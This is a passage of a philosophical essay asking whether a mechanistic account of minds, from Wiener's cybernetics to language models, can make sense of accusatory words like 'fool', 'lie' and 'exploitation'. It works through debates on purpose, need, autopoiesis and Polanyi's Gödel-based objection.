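# Can an Automaton Account Give Meaning to Words Such as Fool, Lie and Exploitation?

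## The three words, the automaton and the question

Philosophers of mind and language ask whether a machine can mean anything by the words it produces. Some answer that it cannot, because a machine only responds to physical patterns and a pattern by itself means nothing. Their answer also has consequences for human beings, since many scientists and philosophers hold that we are physical mechanisms too. If no mechanism can mean anything, then either that view of human beings is wrong or human speech is as meaningless as the machine's. Words of accusation such as "fool", "lie" and "exploitation" are good test cases because anyone who uses them seriously is claiming much more than that certain sounds and movements took place.

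The words "fool", "lie" and "exploitation" all occur within a two-page span of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the book to name the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His first chapter treats both under one theory of "automata, whether in the metal or in the flesh", whose main terms are message, noise, quantity of information and coding. In this theory, a photocell or microphone acts as a sense organ, a motor acts as a muscle, and stored information is the analogue of memory. A machine whose rules of operation change with the data that have passed through it does something "not unlike the process of learning". Thermostats, target-seeking missiles and the new computing machines already fitted the description. John von Neumann, reviewing *Cybernetics* in 1949, similarly wrote of "the neural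 quasi-automaton".

In the eighth chapter, on society, Wiener first discusses how animals and people in groups share information. He then turns to the belief that free competition steadies itself, which he thinks the evidence contradicts. He treats the market as a game and says von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games applies to it. In that theory every player always follows the policy with the greatest expected reward. With many players, the usual result is instability, as coalitions form and then break up in betrayal and deception. But Wiener also thinks the perfectly clever, perfectly ruthless player is an abstraction. "Where the knaves assemble, there will always be fools", he writes, and the knaves make more by exploiting the fools than by playing against each other. The fool does not look after his own ultimate interest, and his behaviour is about as predictable as a rat's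 in a maze. One "policy of lies" makes him buy a certain brand of cigarettes. Another, the party hopes, makes him vote for its candidate or join a political witch hunt. The knaves learn which policies work from audience ratings, straw votes and opinion samples.

Wiener calls these people "merchants of lies" and "exploiters of gullibility". He says they do not always succeed, because nobody is wholly a fool or wholly a knave. In a village, the neighbours can make life so uncomfortable for a cheat that he leaves. In a large society, the rich can protect themselves with privacy, the libel laws and their control of the means of communication.

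Wiener is accusing people here whom he had already classed as automata. He had not claimed that his new kind of automaton left more room for morality than the old clockwork kind. In the first chapter he wrote that the new mechanics is "fully as mechanistic as the old" on every point with the slightest bearing on morality or religion. How, then, can one living automaton be a knave and another a fool?

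Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, found a similar tension throughout Wiener's writing, between his humanistic values and his picture of people as devices for control and communication. She criticizes his outlook as a whole, above all the free and self-governing individual he wanted to protect. The philosopher W. Mays, in a book review of the early 1950s, addressed the vocabulary more directly. He argued that physics can explain how a control system transmits energy, but that it is a control system because people use it to carry out their decisions. Cybernetics had therefore brought engineering concepts "heavily impregnated with value judgments" into the study of the nervous system. If Mays is right, Wiener's language for automata was never purely mechanical, and the moral words beside it are less surprising. That would do little to support the automaton account, because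 the purposes involved would still be the engineers'.

Wiener has some defence. He stressed the limits of his comparison between organisms and machines in his later book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (quoted in Popova, 2018). In the eighth chapter of *Cybernetics*, he warns that friends who hope to extend the methods of natural science to society are too optimistic. Perhaps he wrote about knaves as a citizen and about automata as a theorist, but the two roles are hard to separate in his text. The rat in the maze is a laboratory animal, and "homeostasis", his word for what markets lack and villages have, is a term from physiology.

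Folly cannot be the same as predictability, though Wiener could easily be read as equating the two, which would make "fool" a good description of an automaton. He grants that game theory often gives a definite line of play for two-player games, so a perfectly intelligent player may be perfectly predictable too. The fool differs from that player in failing to look out for his own interest, which presupposes that he has one and that there are better and worse ways of serving it. Wiener's summary of what the automata of his day contain includes sense organs, effectors and the equivalent of a nervous system, but not interests.

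### What an automaton is

An automaton is a system whose present state and physical input determine its next state and its output, either by rule or with set probabilities. For example, a shop might have a scale for checking packets that should weigh 500 grams. A full packet closes an electrical contact, and a light one leaves it open. The scale contains a switch with two positions, A and B, and issues a label after each packet.

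| Present state | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | contact closed (full packet) | A | blank label |
| A | contact open (light packet) | B | blank label |
| B | contact closed (full packet) | A | blank label |
| B | contact open (light packet) | B | label reading LIE |

The scale prints LIE whenever a light packet comes straight after another light packet. A light packet produces a blank label in state A and LIE in state B, so the scale has a kind of one-packet memory. The table has no entries for sellers, honesty or deception. An engineer could replace the printed word with a blue lamp without changing anything else.

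The scale would still be an automaton if, in state B, it printed LIE for only nine in ten light packets, chosen at random. Wiener writes that "Tyche is as relentless a mistress as Ananke", using the Greek names for chance and necessity. He says the chance events of quantum theory are not the moral freedom that Augustine's followers had in mind. Adding randomness therefore doesn't help anyone who thinks the scale is too rigid to mean what it prints.

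The definition sets no limit on size. It covers language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. The text so far fixes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a random draw selects one. Whether the definition covers human beings is disputed. Mechanism is the view that physical causes can fully explain everything a system does, people included, without any mention of purposes or reasons. This goes beyond calling people automata, because one could accept that a brain passes from state to state as the definition requires and still think that reasons explain what the person does. A chess program is a modest parallel, since the currents in its chip and the threat to its queen both explain its move.

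### Aboutness, correctness and words that judge

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, not doing something on purpose. A customer's belief that the bakery closes at six is about the bakery, while the customer's weight is not about anything.

The blue line on a road map is about a river because map-makers and drivers take it that way. If everyone forgot how to read maps, it would be a streak of ink. This is derived intentionality, which is aboutness that depends on interpreters. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has in its own right, and the usual candidates are thoughts. A driver's belief that there is a river ahead does not seem to need an interpreter to be about the river.

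Stephen Talbott (1995), in *And the Word Became Mechanical*, calls a computer's borrowed content its "book value" because the intelligence it displays is someone else's, as with a book or a tape recorder. The word on the scale's label seems to be entirely book value. It means what it does because the shopkeeper and the customers read English. It is harder to say whether a machine's own activity, apart from anything people have stored in it, could ever be about something.

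Wiener suggests where content might come from. He imagines himself in the woods with a man whose language he does not know. He watches for the moments when the man shows interest, follows his glance, and remembers what he sees there. Before long he knows what matters to the man, though neither has said anything the other could understand. Wiener concludes that "a signal without an intrinsic content may acquire meaning". This is a believable account of how meaning passes between two people, but both can already attend to things and care about them before the exchange begins. The example therefore involves original intentionality from the start, and leaves open whether anything like the scale could have it.

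A judgement is normative when it concerns what is correct, justified or owed, rather than merely what happens. If a cashier owes four coins and hands back three, a film of the transaction will show the three coins, but not that a fourth was due, which is a normative judgement. Similarly, the table determines what the scale prints, but not whether the scale ought to have printed it.

Thick terms both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a neighbour stingy describes how he spends money and criticises him for it. "Bad" is a thin term because it expresses disapproval but gives little information about what he did, while "spends forty pounds a week" only describes him. "Fool", "liar" and "exploiter" are all thick. This matters for machines because one might track the facts that usually go with such a word without understanding the judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether the description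 and the judgement can be separated in this way.

### Three questions

Asking whether moral words "mean anything" for a machine raises at least three questions, though people often treat them as one.

The question *Can an automaton mean anything by the word "lie"?* treats the automaton as the speaker. The scale prints the word and presumably means nothing by it. The seller who sends out underweight packets may still be a liar, and the fact that the scale is only a switch and a spring does not clear him.

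*Can "liar" be true of an automaton?* Here the automaton is the one being called a liar. A small child can deceive a parent about a broken cup before learning the word "lie", and someone too honest ever to tell a lie may still understand what one is. A machine might therefore understand the word "liar" without being one, or the reverse.

*If people are mechanisms too, do such words keep their meaning when said of people?* In this case the accuser and the accused are both mechanisms, which is the position Wiener's readers are in. Three claims cannot all be true: that no automaton means anything by its words, that human beings are automata, and that human beings mean things by their words. Very few people want to give up the third. Philosophers who deny meaning to machines usually conclude that people are not automata. A mechanist who wants to keep calling people knaves must instead say that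 some automata mean things by their words, and explain how.

A complete physical explanation of a mark does not show that nobody meant anything by it, so it is not enough to establish the sceptical answer. A thought experiment in the first chapter of *Cybernetics* supports this point, although Wiener uses it to make a point about the direction of time. He imagines an intelligent being whose time runs opposite to ours and who draws a square as a signal to us. We would see the remains of the figure before the figure itself. It would look like a curious crystallization that natural laws fully explained, and its meaning would seem as accidental as the faces people see in cliffs. Yet the being meant something by it. The story gives the mechanist no further support, since Wiener stipulates an intelligent sender without explaining what its intelligence consists in.

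### What the three words seem to require

The word "fool" seems to apply only to someone who falls short of a standard of good sense and could lose by it. A man who pays twice for the same coat is a fool, but calling a vending machine a fool for accepting a washer as a coin would be a joke.

The word "lie" involves assertion and belief, since a liar ordinarily asserts something he believes to be false. A stopped clock can mislead people, but it does not lie, because it has no beliefs and asserts nothing. Wiener seems to have noticed this difficulty, because he immediately corrects his "policy of lies" to a policy of statements irrelevant to the truth.

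"Exploitation" in its accusing sense requires a victim who has interests and another party who gains from him unfairly. A mining company can exploit a seam of coal without wronging it, because coal has no interests, but the company wrongs its miners if it exploits them.

Together, the three words appear to require the following, and the case for or against the automaton depends on whether a mechanism can meet each requirement.

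- A purpose of the system's own, beyond the one its makers or users have for it. Hans Jonas, a philosopher and an early critic of cybernetics, denied that feedback could provide this.
- Symbols that are about something for the system that handles them, and not only for whoever reads the output.
- The possibility of error, so that a state or a word can be wrong about a thing and does not merely follow from it.
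- Belief, and the ability to assert something to someone.
- Interests that another party can damage or take unfair advantage of.
- A place in a social practice whose members hold one another to standards of sense, honesty and fairness.

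## Having a purpose and serving one

Five years before *Cybernetics*, Wiener had argued in a joint paper that some machines are purposeful in themselves. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to defend the idea of purpose, which scientists distrusted because they associated it with causes that come after their effects. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, and Julian Bigelow was an engineer who worked with Wiener on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to that project. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that narrow the gap between one state of affairs and another.

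### Goals, errors and feedback

Rosenblueth and his co-authors look only at what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring its internal structure. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the object's remaining distance from the goal determines its next movement.

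They grant that the words "may be interpreted" are vague, and they appeal to human action to make them less so. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that purpose, and the movement follows automatically, without her commanding particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. They therefore regard the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact.

They argue that not all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal, a clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any particular final condition, and people can fire a gun at random. But they call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

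A simple version of such a torpedo might work like this. Let *e* be the angle between its heading and the direction of the ship, and let the steering gear turn it back by *k* times that angle at each step. Then:

*e* (next step) = (1 − *k*) × *e* (this step)

Suppose the torpedo starts ten degrees off course. If *k* is 0.5, the error falls to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. If *k* is 1.5, the torpedo swings past the right heading to 5 degrees on the other side, then back to 2.5, and still homes in. If *k* is 2.5, the error grows to 15 degrees and then 22.5, on alternate sides, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same widening swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further until the water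 spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

The patient is a problem for this definition, though, because he still wants a drink after the spill. His feedback has failed but his purpose remains, and we call the spill a failure because of what he wanted. The torpedo with the bad setting wants nothing, so we can call its miss a failure only if we know what the navy ordered. The frog in the same paper raises a similar doubt. It strikes at a fly too fast for any signal from the fly to correct the movement, yet the paper still classes the strike as purposeful. Feedback looks like a good way to reach a goal, but something else seems to make it a goal.

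### Taylor's objections

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* contains a criticism of these definitions by Richard Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, followed by a reply and a rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a perfectly still object "behaves" on the 1943 definition if the things around it are moving. He also noticed that the word "correlation" appears there only once, undefined, and he took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading almost anything can be a goal. For example, a firework carries its own energy, and if it lands in a greenhouse, the greenhouse could count as its goal because the two then stand in a definite spatial relation.

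Taylor also imagined a torpedo that its target ship pulls in by a rope. This torpedo reaches the ship too, and if a wave knocks it sideways, the rope brings it back into line. The 1943 classification excludes this case because the rope supplies the energy, which makes the torpedo passive. But if the torpedo has its own propeller and the rope only turns its nose, it is active, and a signal from the target corrects its course. A defender of the definition should probably accept this second case as teleological, since a rope is just a crude way of sending a signal. Accepting it is consistent, but it shows how little the definition requires.

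*Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor, gives the example of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls. Perhaps it makes none if the analysis is about the car's path, and the man should jump the same way in either case. But words of accusation depend on this difference, which the analysis of behaviour ignores. A court would try a human driver for attempted murder, whereas if there were no driver, the police would look for whoever set the controls.

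In his rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose in terms of what an agent wants and believes. The belief may be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, though he had never thought about it. Taylor added that the feedback thesis was not new, because Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, including its examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had proposed his own view that an action is purposeful when it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects.

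An account of this kind can explain the pursuit of a goal that does not exist. A man can search a coat for keys that he left on the bus, even though the keys cannot send him signals from the coat and his search will never reach the final condition that explains it. But if purpose requires belief, it is at least as hard to find in a machine as belief is, and a bacterium probably has no purposes either. Jonas looked for the source of purpose in something that even a bacterium has.

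### Jonas and the torpedo

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Martin Heidegger, published his essay *A Critique of Cybernetics* in 1953 and later included it in *The Phenomenon of Life*, his main work on the philosophy of biology. He begins with the examples of the 1943 paper. The roulette wheel serves a purpose by being random and the clock by being regular, but everyone in this dispute agrees that the purposes belong to the people who use them. Jonas asks what is different about the torpedo.

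The torpedo can certainly correct its own course. If this makes it purposeful in itself, we should be able to say where in the torpedo the purpose is. The hull and the explosive are poor candidates, which leaves the steering mechanism. Jonas compares this mechanism with a human pilot who does the same job. When a pilot steers, the purpose is his and the vessel is his equipment. The vessel never shares in his purpose, and it has none after he leaves.

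A commander who wants a ship sunk may not care whether he uses the pilot or the homing device, because either will carry out his purpose. Jonas thinks the cybernetic account tacitly adopts the commander's point of view. In his view, it confuses serving a purpose with having one, because it concludes that the pilot and the device both have a purpose from the fact that both serve the commander's.

Wiener describes the commander's point of view in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He writes that he is aware of the order he gives and of the signal of compliance that comes back, but that it is "irrelevant" to him whether the signal has passed through a machine or a person on the way. This may be a good starting point for a theory of control, but it leaves out whether the person who obeys has other plans.

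Jonas claims that only creatures with needs have goals. An organism has to keep taking in matter and renewing itself, or it ceases to exist. A machine exists whether it is running or idle. Because an organism's existence depends on what it does, he argues, it has a stake in the outcome. He also thinks the cybernetic account, whose two ingredients are sense organs and effectors, leaves out a third that every animal has, emotion or appetite. When a hungry animal sees prey, it gives chase because it wants the prey.

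### What the pilot does and does not prove

The pilot case is convincing, but it does not show that no mechanism has a purpose as a whole. The pilot is a purposeful being inside a larger object, and when he leaves, no purpose remains. This shows only that this particular combination had no purpose beyond his.

The search for the responsible part fails when we search the pilot himself. His purpose is not in his hands, and a surgeon would not find it in one region of his brain that could act on its own. If we conclude from this that he has no purpose, the argument proves far too much. If we say instead that he has his purpose as a whole, then some wholes have purposes that none of their parts has, and the torpedo may be one of them. Failing to find a purposeful part in the torpedo is therefore no reason to deny that it has a purpose.

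The commander's case has a similar limit, because something can serve another's purpose and also have its own. A baker serves her customers' purposes and has her own, and a pilot may follow his orders while hoping to get home. So a device that engineers built to serve them may or may not have a purpose of its own. Jonas does establish that a device's usefulness to a commander is no evidence that it has a purpose.

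A defender of feedback might distinguish organisms from thermostats by where their goals come from. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. A householder sets a thermostat's target temperature, but nobody outside the body sets its target of about 37 degrees. This difference is real, but it falls short of the one Jonas wants. If a manufacturer sealed a thermostat at 19 degrees so that nobody could adjust it, its set point would be internal and permanent, but it would still make no difference to the thermostat whether the room was warm. Jonas's argument therefore depends mostly on his positive claim about need.

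Wiener's other solution was to give up the word "purpose". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he calls "life", "purpose" and "soul" grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking. He treats whether a machine is alive as a semantic question that we may answer however is convenient, and he quotes Humpty Dumpty on making words do what he wants. He prefers to say that organisms and machines are both pockets of order in a world that is becoming more disordered.

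This is a considerable retreat from 1943, when he and his colleagues had called the concept of purpose necessary for understanding certain kinds of behaviour. He does not keep to it, since a few pages later he praises the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's idea of a randomly built machine that "seeks for its own purpose" through learning. The retreat also creates a problem for his passage on knaves and fools. If it is a matter of convenience whether someone has purposes, it is hard to see how a fool could be neglecting his own interest, and calling him a fool becomes a matter of convenience as well.

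### Why information matters to anyone

Jonas thought the omission was worst in the cybernetic picture of society. Wiener argues in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that we can understand society only by studying its messages and means of communication, and he calls communications the cement that holds it together. Jonas found this idea of society extraordinarily empty because it leaves out what the messages are about and why anyone should want them. He thought even a crude theory that begins with people's needs and desires would come closer to the truth.

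The mathematics supports him on one point, since Wiener's measure of information does not depend on whether a message is true or important. Wiener measures the information in a message by the negative logarithm of its probability, so a less probable message carries more. With logarithms to base two, a message with a probability of one in eight carries three bits, whether it is true or a lie, and whether the receiver is idly curious or about to drink from a poisoned well. This is not a fault in a measure of quantity, but a theory of society needs some other way to account for importance.

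Wiener does bring in the idea that Jonas says is missing, that a life can go well or badly, but usually through his examples. He describes a hungry kitten whose pitiful wail makes it "the sender of a message". The hunger explains why the kitten wails and why someone who hears it might fetch some milk, but the theory then covers only the message. Wiener also says that to live effectively is to live with adequate information. This is a fair explanation of why information matters, but it relies on the same idea. The knaves in *Cybernetics* likewise want their audience ratings because they want money. A complete chart of who sends what to whom would not show that one party was living off another.

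### Standards that nobody sets

For a long time, the usual reply to Jonas was that need and purpose are something the observer adds to organisms. On this view, a biologist who says that the heart is "for" pumping blood is using shorthand. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) traces the view back to Immanuel Kant, after whom it became customary. Weber and Varela reject it, relying heavily on Jonas.

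Their starting point is autopoiesis, or self-production, a term that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. In a living cell, a network of chemical processes makes the components that keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. For example, enzymes help make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. Maturana and Varela called living systems machines of this kind and denied that they have purposes, but Varela later changed his mind. He and Andreas Weber came to hold that a thing that continually establishes its own identity thereby becomes "an autonomous center of concern", and that things in its surroundings take on a value in relation to it, as sugar is food only in relation to an organism that it feeds.

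One difficulty is the step from self-production to concern. Jonas defended it partly by appealing to our own experience. He thought we can recognise need in other organisms because we know what it is like to need something. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected in 2016 that this reads human experience into creatures that may have nothing like it. The objection is serious if "concern" means a feeling. But the accounts that followed Weber and Varela don't need concern to be a feeling. They require only that things can go better or worse for an organism by a standard that no observer supplied.

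Autopoiesis alone does not establish even this much, as Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in a 2005 article, *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't. A starving cell that still produces itself meets the definition as fully as a well-fed one, so the definition gives no basis for calling one cell's condition better than the other's. Di Paolo therefore adds a condition he calls adaptivity. A cell falls apart beyond some boundary in the space of its possible states. If *d* is its distance from that boundary, self-production requires only that *d* stay above zero. An adaptive system must also respond differently when *d* is shrinking than when it is growing, at least when the boundary is near, and must act to make a shrinking *d* grow. With this condition added, a system can be at risk, improve or recover while it is still alive.

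The usual illustration is a bacterium such as *E. coli*, which swims in short straight runs and tumbles at random between them. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, so it drifts towards food. The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. In those cases its receptors respond to the chemical and not to any change in how close the bacterium is to starving. The textbook case is therefore a less clear example of an organism monitoring its own prospects than it seems, though the bacterium may still be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense through other parts of its chemistry.

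Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno stated the idea most exactly in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). On their account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions.

- The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
- The organisation of the system in turn produces and maintains the part.
- The system has different parts or processes that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

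The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood around a body that would die without it, and that body feeds and repairs the heart. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in fresh air, but nothing in it has a function because it has no separate organs that do separate jobs. A weak heart falls short of a standard set by what the body and the heart need to continue. This account bases that standard on how the organism works now, unlike theories that base it on what natural selection favoured in the past.

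A sceptic will say that this is a standard only in a weak sense. The heart must pump if the body is to go on living, but a hurricane must also stay over warm water if it is to keep blowing, and no one thinks it makes a mistake when it crosses the coast. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno can answer that the hurricane lacks the division of labour they require, but it isn't obvious why a division of labour should turn a physical requirement into a standard of correctness. A better, more modest answer is that organisms depend on certain conditions to exist and actively work to meet them. This gives a clear sense to saying that something is good or bad for them, though it doesn't show that they ought to exist.

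### From staying alive to being fair

Jonas wanted to show that living things ought to exist, and *Responsibility* (Chernilo, 2017) sets out his argument. Every organism strives to continue, so its existence has a value for it. Since this is true of all living things and does not depend on any human point of view, Jonas concludes that the value is objective and grounds an obligation in favour of existence. He adds that we cannot consistently deny that it is good for there to be purposes, because the denial would itself be a purpose that rejects purpose.

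The first of these arguments shifts from what is good for a creature to what anyone ought to promote. A tapeworm's survival is good for the tapeworm and bad for its host. If every creature has a good of its own, then there are a great many such goods, and many of them conflict, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to promote them all. The argument about denying purpose is no stronger. A man who argues that purposes are worthless has a purpose in arguing, but that doesn't show that it is good for him to have one.

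Norms of honesty and fairness are even harder to derive from survival. If a seller sends out underweight packets and his customers never find out, he eats better than his honest rival, and the cheating does his metabolism no harm. An assistant who reports him may lose her job. By the standard of survival, he has done better than she has. To say that he wronged his customers, we need a standard that gives their interests some claim on him.

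According to Chernilo, Jonas adds here that most living things are centred on themselves or their own kind, while only human beings can systematically see things from the point of view of others, including other species. Jonas ties our special responsibility to this ability. That is plausible, but it means that the move from survival to morality depends on what human beings can do with their minds and institutions, not just on their being alive.

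The idea that a society could supply the missing norms by maintaining itself, much as an organism does, is more promising for etiquette and grammar than for fairness. Some of the philosophers who followed Varela argue that a conversation or a shared practice can come to sustain itself, with standards that belong to no single participant. But a protection racket also sustains itself, by using the money it collects to pay enforcers who collect more. The standards that follow from its self-maintenance require shopkeepers to pay and keep quiet, which is unfair to them.

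The cyberneticians saw the problem. In his 1952 lecture *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and one of the founders of the field, asked what sort of machines could form a society whose conduct would become self-disciplined. He thought the question belonged to science. His question has the merit of not deriving morality from self-preservation. But a gang can be self-disciplined too, so to count as moral, discipline would have to be judged by something besides the group's survival.

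Need therefore helps explain some of the three words more than others. Exploitation requires a victim for whom things can go badly, and things can go badly for a creature with needs. A fool must have interests of his own to neglect, but survival is a poor guide to who is a fool, since a woman who shortens her life by nursing the sick is not necessarily one. Need contributes almost nothing to the meaning of "lie", because a creature could need food and warmth without being able to tell anyone anything.

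### Could anyone build a creature of need?

Jonas's condition does not depend on where a thing came from. Rosenblueth and colleagues remark that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or synthesised in a laboratory. The laboratory cat would have to eat, so if need is what matters, it would have goals in exactly the same sense as a cat that was born, even though engineers made it for their own reasons.

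Existing machines that look after themselves are less convincing. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, his "tortoises", that could return to a hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. A tortoise that failed to get there stopped, but it could start again after Walter carried it back. Ashby's homeostat could change its own settings. It had four connected units, each with a moving needle, and whenever a needle strayed too far, a switch tried a new setting at random until all four settled down. The homeostat did search for a way to keep its needles within limits, and Ashby had not chosen the settings it found, but he had chosen the limits, and exceeding them did the machine no harm. A language model depends even less on its own activity, since its stored numbers stay on a disk whether or not anyone runs it.

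But Jonas draws too sharp a contrast between the organism that must keep going and the machine that can rest. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss, can dry out until no metabolism is detectable and revive when it rains. Seeds and frozen embryos can also stay idle for years. Jonas might reply that a dried tardigrade has no goals at the moment, or that it still counts because of the life it had and may have again. Either reply makes continuous activity a matter of degree, and a robot that had to make and replace its own parts to last would be well on the way to meeting the condition.

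Whether such a robot could be an automaton depends on a dispute about organisms. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger and four co-authors argue that organisms are fundamentally not computational. An algorithm works on a problem that someone has already made definite, whereas an organism has to pick out what is relevant, in a world with no fixed list of things that might matter, before it can apply any rule. They hold that no formal procedure can completely capture this ability, and that it arises from the way living things produce and maintain themselves.

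If they are right, a living thing cannot serve as an example of an automaton with a purpose of its own. But their argument seems to conflate two claims. It may well be impossible to write down in advance everything that could ever matter to a bacterium, but its molecules could still pass from state to state with definite probabilities, which is all an automaton needs by definition. Self-production also seems to be computable. Mossio, with Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart, expressed one well-known version of it in 2009 in the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical language for describing computation.

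However, a computation that represents self-maintenance need not have anything at stake. In *Computational Life*, also from 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a computer's memory with short random programs and let them run into one another and rewrite each other's code. They neither told the programs to reproduce nor rewarded them for it, but in several of the simple programming languages they tried, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over. This is good evidence that replication can arise in a purely computational setting, and it removes one reason to think that life needs an extra ingredient. But Jonas was asking about need, not replication. The computer's power supply and circuits preserve every string of code, whether or not it copies itself, so a program that other programs leave alone lasts without having to do anything.

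## Handling symbols and meaning something by them

On 27 October 1949, the philosophy department at the University of Manchester held a discussion about minds and computing machines. The participants included Alan Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, the physiologist J. Z. Young and Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved into social studies the year before. Polanyi had prepared a short paper for the occasion, and Blum (2010) published it from the archives some sixty years later in *Michael Polanyi*. Polanyi thought no machine could understand the symbols it handles. His objection would apply even to a machine that had needs, whereas Jonas would soon object that machines have none.

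### Polanyi's paper and Turing's reply

Polanyi assumes that a computing machine can do exactly what a formal system can do. A formal system has a fixed list of axioms, which are strings of symbols, and exact rules for deriving further strings from them. He then looks for things that a mind can do and a formal system cannot.

Polanyi begins with Kurt Gödel's discovery, around 1930, that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. He says that when we reflect on how we proved a formula undecidable, we see that it is true and can add it to the axioms. The enlarged system then has another undecidable formula, so we can repeat the process indefinitely. Polanyi concludes that nobody can formalise this procedure of discovery and that only a human mind can carry it out, and he calls the argument conclusive.

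Polanyi next relies on Alfred Tarski, who had shown that a consistent formal language cannot contain the word "true" as applied to its own sentences. To discuss their truth, we need a richer language, called a metalanguage. Polanyi says our minds have no such limit, because we can always reflect on the truth or meaning of what we have just said.

Polanyi then turns to the gap between a rule and its application. Lawmakers in France and Switzerland had tried to bind judges to a strict reading of the legal codes, but systems of interpretation grew up anyway. Polanyi quotes Immanuel Kant's explanation that if we need a rule to tell us whether a case falls under a rule, we will need another rule to apply that one. Kant infers that judgment is a talent that can be practised but not taught. Polanyi adds that nobody can build such a talent into a machine. He thinks scientists use the same talent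 when they decide which conclusions to accept from experience, since he knows of no formal criteria for that decision.

The paper concludes that either the brain works as a machine and does not determine the mind, or it does determine the mind and must obey laws that are so far inconceivable. Polanyi therefore keeps human meaning by denying that people are automata.

In the discussion, Michael Polanyi said that the "semantic function" lies outside anything we can formalise. He later explained the term in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A system of symbols works as reasoning only if someone can identify the symbols, knows what they mean, takes the axioms to assert something and accepts the proofs as proofs. A person does all this while relying on the system.

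Suppose a tenant gives a language model a year of emails from her landlord. In one, he tells her an engineer checked the boiler in March. The gas company's records show no visit, and the model prints "he lied to you". On Polanyi's account, the model has only produced a string of letters. The tenant performs the semantic function when she reads the string as an accusation against her landlord.

In *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the minutes of the meeting, Turing replies that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He adds that we could not work out what program someone had put into even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. He gave an example in an article the next year. His small program on the Manchester computer answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict new replies from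 the ones they had seen. Turing is right that our failure to find the rules is no evidence that there are none.

Polanyi answered that no experiment could decide a logical question. Mays, the critic of cybernetic vocabulary, was at the meeting and later took Polanyi's side. In a comment that Blum quotes, Mays says that Turing identified the mind with the brain, while Polanyi had called only the mind unspecifiable. Perhaps Polanyi's best point is that whoever writes a specification of the mind has to understand it, so the specification relies on some understanding that it does not supply. This is true of the writer, but it doesn't show that the specification is incomplete. A biologist has to digest food to stay alive and write about digestion, but her account of digestion can still be complete.

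### What Gödel and Tarski proved

Polanyi's own copy of the paper has marginal notes in an unknown hand, which Blum thinks could be Turing's. Polanyi claims that nobody can formalise the procedure of discovery. The annotator replied that this is so only within the same language, and wrote, "But we can formalize the meta-language." Polanyi also claims that our minds are not limited in this way, to which the annotator replied, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." Blum considers the first note superfluous, since Polanyi had already included metalanguages in his argument. However, both notes seem to identify real gaps, which are easier to see in the mathematics.

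For a formal system *S*, Gödel constructs a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *S* contains no proof of *G*. If *S* is consistent, it contains no such proof, and so *G* is true. We can write this as:

if *S* is consistent, then *G*

A person can follow this reasoning, but *S* also contains a proof of this conditional. If *S* is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician can go beyond *S* and assert *G* only because she has some other reason to trust *S*. She has good reasons to trust ordinary arithmetic. But a system that matched everything she could ever prove would be enormously complicated, and she might not know whether it was consistent, or even that it described her.

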